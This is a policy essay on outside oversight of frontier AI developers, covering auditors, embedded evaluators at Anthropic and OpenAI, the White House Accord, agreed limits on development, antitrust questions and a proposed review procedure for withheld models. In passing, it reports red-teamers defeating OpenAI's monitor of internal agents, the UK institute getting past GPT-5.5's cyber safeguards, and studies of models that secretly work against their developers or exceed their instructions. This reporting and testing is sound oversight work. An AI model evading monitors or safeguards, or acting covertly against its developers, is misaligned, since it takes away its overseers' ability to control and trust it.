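An auditor chosen and paid by the company it audits may lose the next contract if it publishes a harsh report. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and the industry. They also want researchers to explore other ways of paying auditors. One possibility is a fund that all large developers pay into, with an independent body assigning the auditors. The paper also proposes an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies.

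It may be hard to find enough auditors who don't work for the industry. Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, describes a series of outside experts joining AI companies and notes that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times a typical professor's salary.

Audits could also help with government partnerships, because the paper recommends that agencies require them when they buy AI, especially for defence. The paper's four categories of risk are misuse (which could cover an executive who plots a coup), unintended behaviour, poor information security and social harms such as addiction. But an auditor could check all four without asking why a developer gave its model to one bank and not another.

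### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic gave details of the embedded evaluators that Amodei had promised in September. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six people from the non-profit METR received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

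METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can demand redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly dispute them as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

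The other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs permission to publish. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, on testing models. Anthropic plans to add a middle tier of evaluators who will see more than SecureBio does and publish without approval.

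Anthropic compared the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station inspectors permanently inside the largest banks. The access is similar, but a bank cannot choose or dismiss its inspectors, whereas Anthropic invited METR and has no legal duty to let it stay.

METR lives on donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). In August METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It can therefore offend Anthropic or another AI company without risking its income. But a company could still punish METR by withdrawing the access it needs for this kind of work.

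A separate METR study shows how useful outside access can be and how much redaction can limit its value. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined Anthropic's internal data to estimate how fast the company's models were improving. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR put the pace at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though this estimate is also highly uncertain.

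Outsiders could not have made this estimate, because it relied on test results from unreleased models. The public also learned that Anthropic had finished training three such models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR got 1.9 on the same kind of measure and attributed the higher figure to including newer, unreleased models. The difference is well within the margin of error, but if the pace really has doubled, a six-month delay now leaves the public as far behind as a one-year delay used to.

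Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". In the same statement, reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions.

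His reason is plausible, since a rival could copy a description of what worked, but it is also convenient for a company about to sell shares. Readers cannot judge whether competition or the share sale mattered more, so they have to trust METR. That is still better than having to trust Anthropic, because METR gains nothing from protecting Anthropic's lead.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

Altman promised in September that OpenAI's evaluators would also have "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* gives the terms, quoting the companies' announcements at length.

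| Evaluator | Task | What it may see | What it may publish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see | Its findings, with narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Material for that review | What Anthropic approves |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Selected models, training data and approved staff, over four months | Two reports, with redactions |
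| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model and monitoring records from that run | Its findings, with redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own safety tests | Selected models and test results, over six weeks | Nothing about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models in training | Model internals | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

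Researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said this fell far short of Altman's promise. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That rule would probably discourage employees from reporting something embarrassing.

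Apollo's agreement also restricts how Apollo can use information from staff. For example, if an engineer mentions that OpenAI switched off a monitoring tool for a weekend, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof, perhaps in the logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but it can't repeat what the engineer said.

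UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold material it considers too sensitive, but not simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can examine only agreed claims, models and periods. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack had a similar limit.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees. But three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said the company was retreating from Altman's promise. All three had been closely involved in METR's work on the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled hearing auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" The published terms support the researchers' complaint, though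 as former employees they may hold a grudge.

A narrow assessment can still find serious problems. One person from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and in October they reported several new vulnerabilities. They did not need to read Slack messages to do this, but assessors would need much wider access to learn whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments addresses that question.

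Goodfire's independence is the most doubtful. The main audience for its work is OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi compares the work to contract work. But Goodfire reportedly refused OpenAI's offer to buy it for more than $5 billion, so it isn't simply doing what OpenAI wants. Apollo also has commercial interests, because it supplies companies with a tool for monitoring AI agents.

Courts can compel companies to disclose information. California sued OpenAI in the week of the company's announcement, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accusation is unproven, but if the case reaches trial, OpenAI will have to answer questions that it did not choose.

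Outside evaluators could also examine how much authority a company gives its models. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) defines "AI Handoff" as the process by which people hand significant decision-making power to AI systems, and Apollo also covered the subject in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* on 23 November. A company might withhold a model from the public as too dangerous while letting the model decide which experiments to run or which code to approve. An evaluator who tested only the model's abilities would miss this, so records of who approved each decision matter as much as test scores.

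### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. According to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

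The companies have until 31 December to hire their auditors. OpenAI says its four assessors support its commitments under the Accord, and they may well do so, but Transluce's six weeks with OpenAI's safety tests are not an audit of the company's controls. An auditor of those controls would ask who can remove a model's safeguards, who approves exceptions, and whether anybody checks the records afterwards.

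The Accord's advantage over embedded evaluation is that it covers six companies, including Meta and xAI. Its main weakness is that each company hires its own auditor and the only supervisor is an administration that also buys these companies' models. After the administration's dispute with Anthropic, an auditor who found that an agency was misusing a withheld model would have little reason to expect the White House to welcome the report.

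### Limits agreed between rivals

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to build models beyond a common limit until they can understand and monitor AI better. Altman endorsed the idea. Pachocki did not say what the limit should be or when it should start, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026).

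The limit would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of a model's prediction error. OpenAI publishes the logarithm of this figure, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If these are natural logarithms, the perplexities are e^0.99 ≈ 2.7 and e^0.91 ≈ 2.5. On average, GPT-3.5 was therefore about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely pieces of text. Pachocki thinks new abilities may appear between 0.68 and 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, but he doesn't know what they would be and did not propose that range as the limit.

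Developers can't yet compare their perplexity figures because each tests its models on different data. Perplexity also misses gains from later training, so Pachocki wants to combine it with other measurements. An outside body would probably have to hold the test text in secret so that developers couldn't train on it.

If an agreement made every developer stop at the same point, withholding a model would bring a smaller advantage, because the leader could not use its secret model to build a much better one. But the agreement would not require anyone to release a model, so companies could all keep their models internal while they waited. The easiest way to break the limit would be with a model that nobody outside the company knew about. The proposal therefore needs evaluators with access to training runs, like METR's staff at Anthropic.

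Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, suggest a softer form of pacing. Above a set threshold, the government would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research towards making automation safer or spreading existing AI. This would allow some progress to continue, but officials would have to distinguish risky research from safe research, and the two often use the same tools.

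Competition law may hinder any agreement between developers. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and an agreement among rivals not to make better products looks much like one. The companies would say that they were preventing a catastrophe, but a new competitor with its own safe method might accuse them of protecting their market.

American officials withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*, an opinionated blog post, says that the Justice Department and the FTC asked for ideas for new guidelines in February 2026 but had not issued any after comments closed in May. One group suggested protecting research collaborations whose members together hold less than 25 percent of the market. That limit would probably exclude an agreement among all the leading developers, who would have to take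 part for it to do much good.

AI Central also cites an argument in ProMarket that Project Glasswing itself might break the Sherman Act. A violation seems less likely here than with a joint limit on development, since a supplier can usually choose its customers. The argument would be stronger if Anthropic's partners had agreed among themselves to keep a rival out, but there is no public evidence that they did.

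Congress could exempt safety agreements from competition law. A sensible exemption would cover shared tests and limits on dangerous training, but not prices, customers or product launch dates. It would also expire, and it would require the companies to publish their agreement. Alternatively, Congress could set the limits itself, so that companies would not need to agree on them.

The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, has proposed giving developers an exemption in return for regularly releasing models with open weights. The public would get something in return for the lost competition, but how much would depend on the release schedule. If a company released a year-old model once a year, the newest one the public could download would be between one and two years old. If it released one every three months, the newest would be at most 15 months old.

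The best open-weight models were only 4 to 7 months behind in hacking skills in mid-2026, so releasing a year-old model might add little for users. It would help researchers more, because they could study the weights of a leading American developer's model. Releasing the weights after a year is riskiest for a model with a dangerous skill, because a year may be too short a wait.

### A public commons and money for repairs

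A public research commons would give universities, small companies and independent testers shared computing, data and models. It addresses the complaint that a few companies decide who may do frontier research. It would also train people who could later audit those companies without having worked for them. But a commons with a small budget would always be behind the companies, and if the government ran it, officials could choose the users much as companies do now. An independent board and published rules for sharing computing time would reduce that danger.

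Spending on resilience would make a dangerous capability less dangerous and so reduce the reason to withhold it. Fist and colleagues include such spending among their seven areas for action. They also say that no measure should create a regulator that someone could easily misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies. Paying for software repairs meets that condition more easily than requiring a licence does, because paying a volunteer to fix a program gives nobody control over a model.

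The cost could be modest. By 2 November, maintainers had not visibly patched 4,458 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported in open-source software. If each takes an engineer two working days, and an engineer works 220 days a year for $200,000, patching them all would take about 41 years of one person's work and cost about $8 million. That is less than a tenth of the $100 million in free use that Anthropic offered its partners. The real figure could be several times higher and still be affordable, though engineers who know the code are hard to find.

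Repairs do less against other dangers. A software patch can protect a hospital's computers from a known attack, but defenses against a new pathogen, such as vaccines, filters and better disease surveillance, take years. A restriction may therefore have to last much longer for biology.

### A procedure for restricted access

Several of these proposals could be combined into one procedure. A developer would publish its criteria for access and record its reasons for withholding a model. Applicants could appeal a refusal, the restriction would expire, and outsiders could examine the model and publish what they found. The procedure would start when staff begin using the model regularly, because otherwise a developer could avoid it by not sharing the model with anyone outside the company.

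Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a developer finishes a model that turns software flaws into working attacks far better than any public model. It registers the model with an independent panel that all large developers fund but that neither they nor the White House can dismiss. The developer gives the danger of misuse as its reason for withholding the model and supplies the test results. If it is also short of chips, it has to say so. The panel sees the full record, and the public sees a summary.

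The developer would publish its criteria for granting access. An applicant would have to run systems that many people depend on, be able to protect its account and have staff to make repairs. Published criteria would have avoided part of the confusion over GPT-5.6. Hashim complained that the government intervened in that case without any defined standard for what made a model safe to release. The developer could still keep its hacking test questions secret.

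Suppose a rural hospital group applies for access to the model, and the developer refuses because the group has no security team. The developer cites this criterion in its refusal, so the group knows what to contest. It appeals, and within two weeks the panel decides that a security contractor may use the model on the group's behalf. Under Project Glasswing, the group would have had no formal appeal.

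The restriction expires after 90 days, on 30 May, unless the panel renews it. Before then, outside testers attack the safeguards of the exact version that the developer wants to release, because the developer may have changed them since an earlier test. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a way past all of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version before release.

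The testers publish their results without needing the developer's permission. They leave out details that would help an attacker, and if the developer wants to remove anything else, the panel decides. If the safeguards fail, the panel can extend the restriction for 60 days at a time. From the second extension on, the developer must also share the model with at least two independent bodies, so that the developer doesn't keep exclusive access. If the problem is that the model exceeds its instructions, the panel limits internal use as well.

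Claude Fable 5 came out well within 90 days of Claude Mythos Preview, so this procedure might not have led to an earlier public version. But outsiders would have learned before the release why the company restricted the model, why it chose its partners and whether the safeguards worked.

Appeals to the panel might take too long. If 5,000 organisations apply for access, the developer accepts 200 and a quarter of the others appeal, the panel has 1,200 cases. At ten a day it needs 120 working days, and the first 90-day restriction would expire long before it finished. The panel could decide a few typical cases and apply the results to similar applicants, but some would get the wrong decision.

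Extensions could also become routine. The panel would be blamed if it released a model and hackers used it to shut down a power station, but if it restricted the model for another year, the people who would have benefited may never find out. The requirement to share the model after the second extension makes delay less attractive to the developer but doesn't change the panel's incentives.

A government could override the procedure. The Commerce Department could impose export controls on the model the day after the panel approved it. The department imposed such controls on Fable 5 three days after release. Only Congress could require the department to give the panel its reasons. A defence agency could also ask the developer for a less restricted version under a secret contract, and the panel could learn of the contract only if it had members with security clearances.

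The most serious failure would be a developer never registering its model. The panel could look for unexplained use of chips, and evaluators might find the model if they had wide enough access. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI covers only particular models and approved staff, so evaluators working under it would be unlikely to find an unregistered model. A researcher who knew about the model could report it, but would need legal protection that current state laws do not clearly give.

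| Proposal | Wider capability gap | Influence through governments and contractors | Loss of outside scrutiny |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oversight boards and confidential reports (Stix and colleagues) | No direct effect | Could make it worse if companies trade information for favours | Officials learn more, the public does not |
| Sharing with several parties (Davidson and colleagues) | Narrows it for the recipients only | Helps if the recipients are independent of each other | More people can test the model |
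| Audits of whole companies (Brundage and colleagues) | No direct effect | Helps if agencies require audits of what they buy | Helps, but cannot yet rule out deception |
| Embedded evaluators | Can measure it | Little effect so far | Helps more at Anthropic than at OpenAI |
| White House Accord | No direct effect | Weak, because the supervisor is also a customer | Depends on whom the companies hire and what they publish |
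| Common limits on development (Pachocki) | Could stop it growing | Could protect established companies from competitors | Works only if outsiders can inspect training |
| Exemption in return for open weights (Manhattan Institute) | Narrows it after a delay | Gives agencies and firms alternatives to one supplier | Helps for the released models |
| Public research commons | Narrows it a little | Depends on who chooses the users | Trains independent testers |
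| Spending on repairs | Allows earlier release of cyber models | Little effect | No direct effect |
| Procedure for restricted access | Limits how long it lasts without review | Weak against secret contracts and government orders | Helps if the developer registers the model |
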